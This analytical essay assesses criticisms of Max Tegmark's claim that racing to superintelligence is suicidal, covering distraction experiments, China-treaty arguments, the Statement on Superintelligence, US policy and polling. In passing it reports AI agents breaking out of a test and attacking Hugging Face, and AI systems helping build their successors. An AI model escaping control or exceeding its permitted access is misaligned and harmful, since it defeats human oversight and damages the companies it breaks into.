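Events in 2026 have made part of this objection outdated. In 2023 the Washington Post described extinction from AI as "a purely hypothetical risk" that came from thought experiments. Extinction is still hypothetical, but escape from human control is no longer only a thought experiment, since OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described companies that admit they may not be able to control their own models. It also reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thought the company's new model, Astra, might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. Brockman has obvious commercial reasons to think so, and people disagree about what would count as AGI. This makes it harder to call the survey result outdated, particularly as it concerned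 only scaling.

An opinion piece in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, replied that nobody can dismiss the consequences as science fiction "while the industry treats superintelligence as a business plan". Companies' plans to build superintelligence don't prove that it is possible, but their heavy spending on the attempt makes the question harder to ignore.

In *Big bang, low bar*, the Cambridge philosopher Price (2024) gave a fuller reply, this time to the editors of the journal Nature, who had contrasted "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk with serious discussion of "actual risks". Price argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. In 1986 managers overruled the engineers who warned that cold weather would make the seals on the space shuttle Challenger fail, and seven people died. NASA's managers said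 they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, while engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the chance was about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests the record of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk.

The obvious objection is that such a rule could forbid almost anything if someone describes a large enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. He also insists that the burden of proof falls more heavily on people who want to dismiss the danger, and that they must be extremely sure they are right.

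Price's rule explains why a danger should not be ignored just because it is speculative. It gives less support to Tegmark's wording, since a danger can deserve attention without being likely enough to make a race suicidal. Nor can the rule settle the argument about China. A permanent dictatorship armed with superintelligence would also be a catastrophe, so those who want to race can use the same rule to argue for taking that danger seriously even if it is unlikely.

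### Whose interests the warnings serve

AI Now's second objection is that warnings of extinction help the companies whose work they condemn. In its account, talk of AGI keeps money flowing into data centres and makes the technology seem inevitable, because if one company does not build it another will. This gives governments an excuse not to regulate. AI Now calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", citing Eric Schmidt, who dismissed data centres' harm to the climate because he thought AGI was more likely than human cooperation to solve climate change. It argues that people who warn of extinction credit AI with the same immense powers, and so end up advertising it. They also encourage the idea that America must keep such dangerous tools away from China, which AI Now sees reflected in American export controls.

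A race of this kind has a precedent in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration started a billion-dollar programme to advance AI, partly from fear that Japan would dominate the field. AI Now says everyone regards the programme as a failure. On this view, a race to superintelligence would waste money and achieve little, but it would hardly be suicidal.

Tegmark has a good reply to the point about China. He calls the contest a suicide race to stop people reasoning that because AI is dangerous, China must not have it first. AI Now could answer that audiences remember the danger and forget the rest of his argument, as some reporters who covered him did. But it infers this from the direction of American policy, and some people favour export controls simply to keep America ahead. For its point about China, AI Now cites "There Can Be No Winners in a US-China AI Arms Race", by Alvin Wang Graylin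 and Paul Triolo. That title is consistent with Tegmark's own argument.

Some critics on the left have the same suspicion of those who want to win the race. The Common Dreams opinion piece *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* (2026) accuses the American government and technology companies of using fear of China to persuade the public to support building more AI. Tegmark says much the same about lobbyists. But someone who thinks the race is mainly a sales pitch has little reason to fear that anyone will build superintelligence.

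The industry's spending counts against the idea that it welcomes these warnings. According to NonZero's *AI and the New McCarthyism*, Brockman has put $25 million into Leading the Future, a political fund behind the group Build American AI. After Sanders invited two Chinese academics to discuss AI safety with Tegmark at the Capitol in April 2026, Build American AI's director circulated posts accusing the senator of catering to the Chinese Communist Party. Companies that profited from extinction warnings would have little reason to fund such attacks. But they might like how the warnings excite investors and still dislike the regulation that follows, so AI Now may still be partly right.

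*Bernie Sanders's AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams*, in the conservative Daily Wire, compared Sanders's proposed pause to the License Raj, India's old system of business permits, which big firms learned to navigate but small ones could not. The comparison suits a licensing scheme better than a ban on superintelligence, which would stop the largest laboratories first. A pause might still protect their position, because they could keep selling their existing models while nobody was allowed to overtake them.

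Someone could accept all these accusations and still think that whoever built superintelligence would lose control of it, since companies can profit from a true warning.

### The test of the distraction argument

Nature's editors also compared talk of doomsday to a magician's sleight of hand, because it draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. The worry about distraction has not gone away. In December 2025 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave a talk titled "Are We Having the Wrong AI Nightmares?" to nearly 10,000 people at NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, according to Princeton University's *Zeynep Tufekci Delivers Keynote Address at neurIPS 2025 in San Diego, CA* (2025).

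*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the idea on 10,800 people in three online experiments. The first, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines with short lead texts about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

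Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity for catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, when they should have fallen if the headlines distracted people from those harms. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran, however, the increase in the third experiment could easily be chance. In that experiment, people rated immediate harms as likelier than existential ones whatever they had read.

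One result in the second experiment did suggest distraction. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction. The larger third experiment found no such drop. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems right. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI risk, goes further and says the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

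The experiments measured what individuals thought just after reading a few headlines. Many critics are more concerned about legislators' time and research money, which, unlike worry, are limited. A senator who spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend it on biased hiring software, however much he cares about both. Price answers that good regulation has to deal with both kinds of risk anyway, and that today's decisions will limit what people can do later.

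Talk of extinction may also not move people enough to help campaigners. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) says that it has failed to produce sustained public mobilisation. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection with their own lives. A phrase like "suicide race" runs into all three problems. They argue that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, and they tested messages on 1,063 people to check this. Tegmark himself pointed to a present harm when he answered the objection about China at the Capitol in April. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) reported that he talked about chatbots hurting young people and said that legalising "this kind of evil for profit because China makes absolutely no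 sense". This is easier to agree with than the claim about superintelligence, but it gives a government no reason to think that winning the race would harm it.

### The charge of prophecy

In 2023 the Washington Post quoted critics who thought that claims about AI catastrophe "sound closer to a religion than research". Lindsay (2025) developed the comparison at length in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, written for Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Lindsay, who studies cybersecurity and international relations at Georgia Tech, finds that talk of AGI features a godlike machine that arrives on a predicted date, a faithful few who upload their minds to it, and an apocalypse for everyone else. People who fear the machine look for a way to hold off the apocalypse, such as the worldwide moratorium that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wants.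 The investor Peter Thiel, by contrast, casts the regulators as the Antichrist.

Lindsay does not name Tegmark, but a phrase about a race whose only winner is "it" would fit well in Lindsay's collection, as would "machine species" from the Lisbon talk. The resemblance is fair to point out and may explain why some audiences stop listening, but it has no bearing on whether the builder would lose control. Nuclear missiles are real, even though people have described nuclear war in the language of Revelation too.

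Lindsay's more serious argument is that AGI stories contradict themselves, and anything follows from a contradiction. His main example is a book by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, in which AI brings both order and instability. They also write that a competition for one dominant intelligence would probably end either with humanity losing control or with the "supreme hegemony" of a victor. Lindsay takes this as a sign that anything could happen in such stories. But saying that one of two things will happen is not a contradiction. Tegmark and Amodei disagree about how likely each outcome is.

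Lindsay also argues that AI companies would gain from safety rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow, and that defence contractors would gain from the prospect of a Chinese or Russian victory. Tegmark, who wants neither such a victory nor the race, could use the point about contractors to support his own case.

Lindsay's case depends on denying that AGI is coming. He puts the chance that it will appear by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero", and admits that he has no room to defend his reasons properly. His main reason comes from the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that computers "don't give a damn". On this view, computers cannot commit to anything, so people will still have to supply the goals and the judgement.

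No result from 2026 could overturn Haugeland's point, because it is not about how well machines perform. But a machine doesn't need to care about anything to escape control. Whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July gave a damn made no difference to the companies they broke into. Lindsay's near-zero estimate is harder to defend. Nobody has shown a system that exceeds people at everything, which is the standard he sets. But after the progress of 2026, ruling one out for the next fifteen years takes extraordinary confidence, and Price's rule requires that confidence of anyone who wants to dismiss the risk.

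### The charge of naivety about China

The Washington Post's editorial board responded to Sanders's event the next day, 30 April 2026, under the headline "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous", as Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* reported. The Hong Kong news agency 中評社 translated the editorial's opening in *人工智能安全亟待列入中美峰會議程*, a commentary urging China and the United States to put AI safety on their summit agenda. The editors wrote that Sanders was as naive as he had been during the Cold War and had hardly ever met an enemy of America he thought he could not work with. They said he was playing into Beijing's hands by obstructing American AI.

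The first part of this is about Sanders. The second depends on the assumption, which Tegmark rejects, that whatever slows America down must benefit China. The Hong Kong commentators called the editorial a personal attack. They accepted that the two countries would compete over AI and could hardly cooperate on core technology, but thought this made it more important to coordinate on preventing misjudgements. Sanders can be just as personal. Common Dreams reported that when the Post attacked another of his AI proposals, he pointed out that the paper's owner, Jeff Bezos, was spending $200 billion on AI and robotics. Mentioning the conflict of interest was reasonable, but it didn't show that China would cooperate.

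Tegmark was dismissed in the same way. Dossier's *Bernie's Beijing Panel and the Horseshoe AI Doomers*, a partisan newsletter article, called him a "chief evangelist" of a doctrine that amounts to unilateral disarmament. It devoted much of its space to the past of Steve Bannon, who had signed Tegmark's Pro-Human AI Declaration. Bannon's past has nothing to do with who would win a race to superintelligence. The article's complaint about the Chinese guests is more relevant, because Xue Lan chairs a government expert committee and Tegmark's argument depends on what the Chinese government wants. An official adviser may know more about that than an outsider, but he also has reasons to make his government look cautious. Xue told the Capitol audience that the story of an AI race between the United States and China was "inaccurate", which is awkward for both Tegmark and his critics.

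Butler came closer to discussing the payoffs in *Bernie the Dupe*, a column for the Wall Street Journal's opinion newsletter. He granted that some possible futures with AI were frightening, but said that about the scariest he could think of was one in which a "totalitarian geopolitical adversary", meaning China, shaped the technology. That fear is a reason not to stop alone, but not a reason to continue once China has stopped, so Butler needed to show that China would cheat. He recalled that the Soviet Union often broke its agreements and said that only American force made it comply. That record supports inspections and penalties at least as much as it counts against a treaty, and he conceded that the superpowers did limit nuclear weapons "to some extent".

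Sanders uses the same history for the opposite purpose. In *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, he said that Reagan and Gorbachev had negotiated at the height of the Cold War, and he asked Trump and Xi to work towards a treaty banning superintelligence. But Reagan and Gorbachev each kept a large arsenal to retaliate with if the other cheated. Hunter Ash objected that a country without superintelligence would have nothing comparable.

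The best argument against a treaty came from a writer who took the risks seriously. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, published in August 2026, examined the record of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which supporters of an AI agreement often cite as a model. Five recognised nuclear powers existed when countries ratified it, and four more countries have acquired the bomb since. The article credited American protection, more than the treaty, with persuading allies such as Japan and South Korea not to acquire nuclear weapons.

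The obvious reply to the comparison with nuclear weapons is that countries want those weapons because they can control them. Pakistan's arsenal protects it from India, whereas on Tegmark's account a Pakistani superintelligence would protect nobody, including Pakistan. The comparison therefore assumes that superintelligence would benefit the country that built it, which Tegmark denies. But it also raises a problem for him. The world has survived four additional nuclear powers, but if any builder of superintelligence would lose control and ruin everyone, an agreement not to build it would be worthless if it failed even once. Tegmark can only hope that self-interest would restrain governments better than it has restrained them over nuclear weapons.

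Other critics denied that China would stop. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* said that an American slowdown "would not be reciprocated" and that the leading country gets to set the safety rules. Responsible Statecraft reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a similar view and objected to Sanders "inviting foreign nationals" to advise Americans on regulation. Donald Trump contradicted the "suicide race" claim more directly than any of the columnists when he said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins", but he gave no reason.

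None of these objections assumes that AI's abilities are limited, so the results of 2026 have not made them outdated. Both sides can cite more capable systems, which make the prize look larger and loss of control look more dangerous. Someone can also fear AI and still doubt the treaty. Amodei called for the industry to slow down that same month, but Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* reported that he thought the "toughest aspect of our situation" was what to do if China did not honour a slowdown.

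## Who took up the claim, and what effect can be shown

Tharoor, Glenn Beck's outlet, a host on Democracy Now! and a 2026 opinion piece on the progressive news site Common Dreams all attributed the phrase "suicide race" to Tegmark. Quoting it does not mean that a writer accepts the argument, and several people have made the same argument in different words.

The Common Dreams piece, a response to Donald Trump's remarks on AI in September 2026, gives more of Tegmark's reasoning than most news reports did. It quotes his line about the AGI "Manhattan Project" and explains why a builder might lose control, with sections on self-improvement, training by reward, and agents that act on their own. But it claims that Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang "reached the same conclusion" in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They warned of sabotage by rivals, which could happen even if a country had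 perfect control of its machine, so someone can accept their warning and reject Tegmark's.

### The same idea in other words

Tristan Harris, who campaigns on the harms of technology, came very close to the claim in October 2025. He wrote that he hoped American and Chinese leaders were listening, and that neither side "wins" by building something far smarter than itself that it "demonstrably cannot control". The blogger thezvi reproduced the comment in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Like Tegmark's answer to Ball, the comment makes loss of control part of its description of the race. As evidence that rivals can agree, Harris said that Xi Jinping had personally asked for the understanding with Joe Biden that kept AI out of nuclear command systems.

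*The AI Ban We Need* (2025), an opinion piece in TIME, opens with the same premise, that "no country, no company, and no person" knows how to control such machines. It blames technology companies for the rush and, like the pause letter, calls on outsiders to stop them.

Academics have reached similar conclusions by reasoning about international relations. Rendall and colleagues write that a superintelligence under one state's control could replace the anarchy of international relations with a hierarchy, but that a superintelligence nobody controlled "might itself become the hierarch". This is the same point as Tegmark's "only winner is 'it'", put in their field's terms. For the danger of losing control in a race, they cite Katja Grace's essay in TIME and an earlier paper by two of the group. Their paper is evidence that some scholars hold the idea, but not that Tegmark's phrase persuaded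 them.

At Bernie Sanders's Capitol event in April 2026, Tegmark himself made the argument without using the phrase "suicide race". According to Pekingnology's transcript, he said that whoever reached superintelligence first "gets the honor of being the ones that lose control of earth". He used the word "suicide" only for a Soviet nuclear attack on America. He said that Reagan and Gorbachev did not trust each other, but each knew it would be suicide for the other side to attack, and that the same kind of knowledge could stop a race to superintelligence.

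The comparison explains well how enemies can restrain themselves without trusting each other. But Soviet leaders had seen nuclear weapons work and knew that America would retaliate, while nobody has seen a superintelligence escape. Tegmark allowed for this when he said the incentives would align "once it becomes better known" among national-security officials that the winner would lose control.

The other three speakers agreed with him to different degrees. David Krueger of the University of Montreal put the risk of catastrophe above 50 per cent if nobody acts. He said the most common reply he heard was "what about China?", often together with the belief that superintelligence is inevitable. He has named his non-profit Evitable in protest at that belief. He answered that nobody could know China would refuse, because the American government had never gone to China, explained the danger and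 proposed stopping.

Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, agreed that there was currently no practical way to keep a superintelligence safe. But he disagreed with Krueger's gloomy view of the future, and thought a superintelligence might be "super altruistic" if people first learned to treat other species better. Xue Lan denied that the United States and China were in an AI race, but then described a global race, which somebody could win, to develop the best model that is safe and reliable. Both Chinese guests wanted cooperation on safety, but neither said that the first country to build superintelligence would ruin itself.

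### A statement without a race

The Statement on Superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute's most widely signed text, does not mention a race. Released on 22 October 2025, it is a single sentence that calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and names no country. A short introduction says that a growing number of people "oppose a rush to superintelligence", but "rush" does not imply a rival.

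Race language appears only in the publicity. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) is the launch announcement, which the institute's website now dates to March 2026. In it, Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and the evangelical leader Walter Kim all spoke of racing, but none mentioned China. Tegmark said that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". Aguirre complained that companies were racing to replace people. Kim warned against racing "without clear and morally informed parameters", which leaves open the possibility of a race that has them.

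The signatories disagree about whether control is possible. The actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. Yoshua Bengio wanted scientists to work out how to "safely advance toward superintelligence". If Fry is right, nobody can ever win the race, but Bengio's view allows that somebody might after enough research. Both could sign the Statement because it calls for a scientific consensus on safety without predicting whether there will ever be one.

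Some of the Statement's supporters would have found it harder to sign a text about the race between America and China. In the institute's newsletter, Akhil listed Steve Bannon and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao among the supporters, and those two would probably not agree on a description of Beijing's intentions. This may be why the institute left the race out, but Tegmark has explained only why the Statement does not define its terms. When people complained about the lack of definitions, he answered that experts could settle the wording of laws once there was the political will for a ban.

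The Statement had more than 29,000 signatures when the conservative organisation Turning Point USA reported the launch, and Akhil later counted almost 65,000, about twice as many as the pause letter had. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The Statement doesn't mention a race, which may have helped it attract signatures, but so may the two and a half years of AI progress since the pause letter and the support of the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The signatures don't measure how many people accept the "suicide race" claim, since people signed for very different reasons.

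The Statement's broad wording left it open to objections. Dean Ball objected that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign", because only a global body with almost unchecked power could enforce it. Others replied that a public statement can establish that many people share a worry before anyone agrees on a remedy. A reader of thezvi predicted that the prohibition would last only until secret military work, or visible progress in China, showed that somebody had ignored it. People had raised the same objection to the pause letter. The Statement contains no answer to it, though Tegmark tries to give one in his argument about the race.

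### Tegmark's two camps

In the same week, Tegmark (2025), in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, divided people who worry about AI into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think superintelligence is inevitable, for reasons such as capitalism or China, so their own company or country should build it first. Camp B says "don't race". Both camps had signed the 2023 warning about extinction, but he wrote that the new Statement separated them, because he had invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign it and none had.

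Camp B is larger than the group who believe in a suicide race. Tegmark lists "1984" among its reasons for opposing the race, meaning a tyranny in which some humans keep control of the machine and use it against everyone else. Someone who objects for that reason expects the race to have a human winner and fears what the winner would do.

Whether someone signed the Statement was not a perfect guide to their views either. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said that nobody should invent superintelligence until they could "prove unequivocally" that it was safe, yet Euronews (2025) found that he had not signed. Tegmark reported that an employee of a leading company would have signed but feared for their career. He invited such people to promise to sign if a certain number of colleagues did, and to choose the number themselves. This is a sensible way out of an assurance game because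 nobody has to go first, and his critics want countries to make the same kind of conditional commitment.

Many who replied on LessWrong objected to dividing people into two sides. One commenter, Raemon, thought that asking people which side they were on would entrench the division, and that it hid the difference between never building superintelligence and waiting until it is safe. Others answered that both positions imply the same course of action for now. A commenter who appears to work at OpenAI declined to sign because "superintelligence" has no agreed definition and because a prohibition would drive the work into secrecy. This commenter encouraged colleagues to sign if they agreed, and did not expect them to suffer for it.

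The most useful objection, in the replies to *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, came from a commenter who felt misunderstood. The commenter thought people should try hard for global coordination and also invest in safety in case it fails, but that "a relatively responsible developer shouldn't unilaterally stop". These are the preferences of a player in an assurance game, and Tegmark's scheme has no camp for people who hold them. He could reply that they belong in Camp A for practical purposes, because they will go on racing until an agreement exists. But they would support the agreement he wants, and he risks losing their support by telling them they are on the other side.

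*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a post written in response, describes the two positions as plans: the first is to stop the race through international coordination and build superintelligence later, and the second is to make things go as well as possible if the race continues. Its author is pessimistic about alignment and works on the first plan, but calls Tegmark's framing "counterproductive". He or she argues that the plans do not conflict, and that even people who prefer the second should publicly support the first, because the second has far more money. One commenter disagreed, arguing that someone who expects to solve alignment and does not try to stop the race has a reason to race faster.

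A few people said they had changed their minds or acted. One had wanted to build AI "before someone evil" but was persuaded by the premise about control, and gave that up after realising how hard alignment is. Another, who already belonged to Camp B, thanked Tegmark for the distinction and had "just signed the statement".

### American policy since July 2025

Official American policy has instead favored competition. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains more than 90 measures. David Sacks, who coordinated the plan, said they were needed because the United States had to win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power. In November 2025, a year after Tegmark's statement against an AGI Manhattan Project, Trump signed an executive order that compared its task to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order was about using AI to speed up scientific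 research and did not adopt the commission's proposal, but it used the same precedent as a model.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay that called on his own industry to slow down and promised independent auditors permanent access to Anthropic's systems. Sam Altman agreed within an hour. The next day, at Trump's golf course in Ireland, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down. He answered that "whoever wins AI wins" and that America was ahead of China and should stay there.

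Amodei changed his position in the essay, having endorsed in 2024 the entente strategy that Tegmark attacked as a suicide race. This does not show that Tegmark persuaded him, because Common Dreams reports that the first reason Amodei gave was that AI systems in his own laboratory had, since about the summer of 2026, been helping more and more to develop their successors. That is close to the second step of Tegmark's argument, but Amodei had seen it happen at his own company. He also asked for a slower race, whereas Tegmark wants nobody to finish it.

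Alexandr Wang, who had urged Trump to win "the AI War", has moved in a similar direction. By autumn 2026 he was in charge of AI at Meta. He warned that people could lose control of self-improving machines and said that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Common Dreams also quoted Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, who pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that governments should intervene. Fithian proposed stopping the training of new frontier models at once and negotiating a deal with China.

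Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would prohibit developing or deploying superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create an agency to oversee the technology. This is close to what the institute wants, and Sanders had given Tegmark a platform five months earlier. But when Sanders argued for a ban that autumn, he cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction, which is far too low to support Tegmark's unhedged claim.

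Nobody involved in these decisions is on record as saying that the phrase changed their mind. A smaller influence would be hard to detect, because over the same period AI systems became much more capable and OpenAI's agents broke out of a test. Those events could have alarmed Amodei, Wang and Sanders even if Tegmark had never used the phrase. The pause letter is a reason not to assume that any influence was helpful. thezvi, who welcomed the letter in 2023 without signing it, now thinks that was a mistake, because opponents have used it for years "as a club" against anyone who raises the risks of advanced AI.

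### What the polls asked

Tegmark's figure of 95 per cent apparently comes from a poll of 2,000 American adults that his Future of Life Institute ran between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reported that only 5 per cent wanted superhuman AI "as quickly as possible". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that 30 per cent wanted it never to be developed and 34 per cent wanted it only after confirmation that it could be controlled and made safe. The article disclosed that the institute funds Transformer's publisher. The remaining 31 per cent or so gave some other answer, and Tegmark counts them all as not wanting a race. At the Capitol he went further and said that 95 per cent "oppose" one.

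A second poll, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 and had a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points.

| Poll | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | When to develop superhuman AI | 30% never, 34% once it is controllable and safe, 5% as quickly as possible |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | "Slow, heavily regulated" development | 73% in favour |
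| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show control | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful systems until research proves them safe | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | The same ban, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Keep AI from America's adversaries | 77% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans in favour |
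| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Coordinate with allies on standards | 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans in favour |

Most Americans evidently want someone to show that very powerful AI is controllable before anyone builds it. Their preference for standards over a ban also fits Tegmark's plan for tool AI better than it fits the pause letter. Both organisations campaign for regulation or publish research supporting it, and people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they give up nothing by agreeing. The choice between standards and a ban is therefore better evidence of what Americans want than the 82 per cent.

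Neither the Future of Life Institute's summary nor the AI Policy Institute's report includes a question asking respondents to choose between beating China and slowing down. A voter could want proof that superintelligence can be controlled and also want America to have it first. Large majorities favor keeping AI from adversaries, which suggests that many voters care who gets it, though that would matter little if every builder lost control.

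The public also seems to doubt that superintelligence would soon follow AGI, as Tegmark's argument requires. In the full report on its poll, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that few people expected expert-level AI to lead quickly to superhuman AI. Half also expected companies to develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards. People who think the race will go on anyway have less reason to want their own country to stop.

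Hoes and Gilardi's experiments tested the distraction argument, not people's views on racing China, so they do not fill this gap. A test of Tegmark's message would randomly assign people to four groups. One group would read that America must win the AI race, and another that the race is a suicide race, with no explanation. A third would read the same phrase with the reason, that whoever builds superintelligence first would probably lose control of it, and a control group would read nothing. Everyone would then say whether America should continue, stop if China stopped under inspection, or stop alone. The researchers would also have to ask who loses a suicide race and why, in case readers took the phrase as a warning about nuclear war.

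The study would need roughly 1,570 people in each group, or more than 6,000 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between two groups when about half of each would favour stopping. It should repeat the questions some weeks later, after participants have heard the reply that China will not stop. Researchers would also need to run it in China and among officials in both countries, because Tegmark's prediction depends on what the two governments come to believe.
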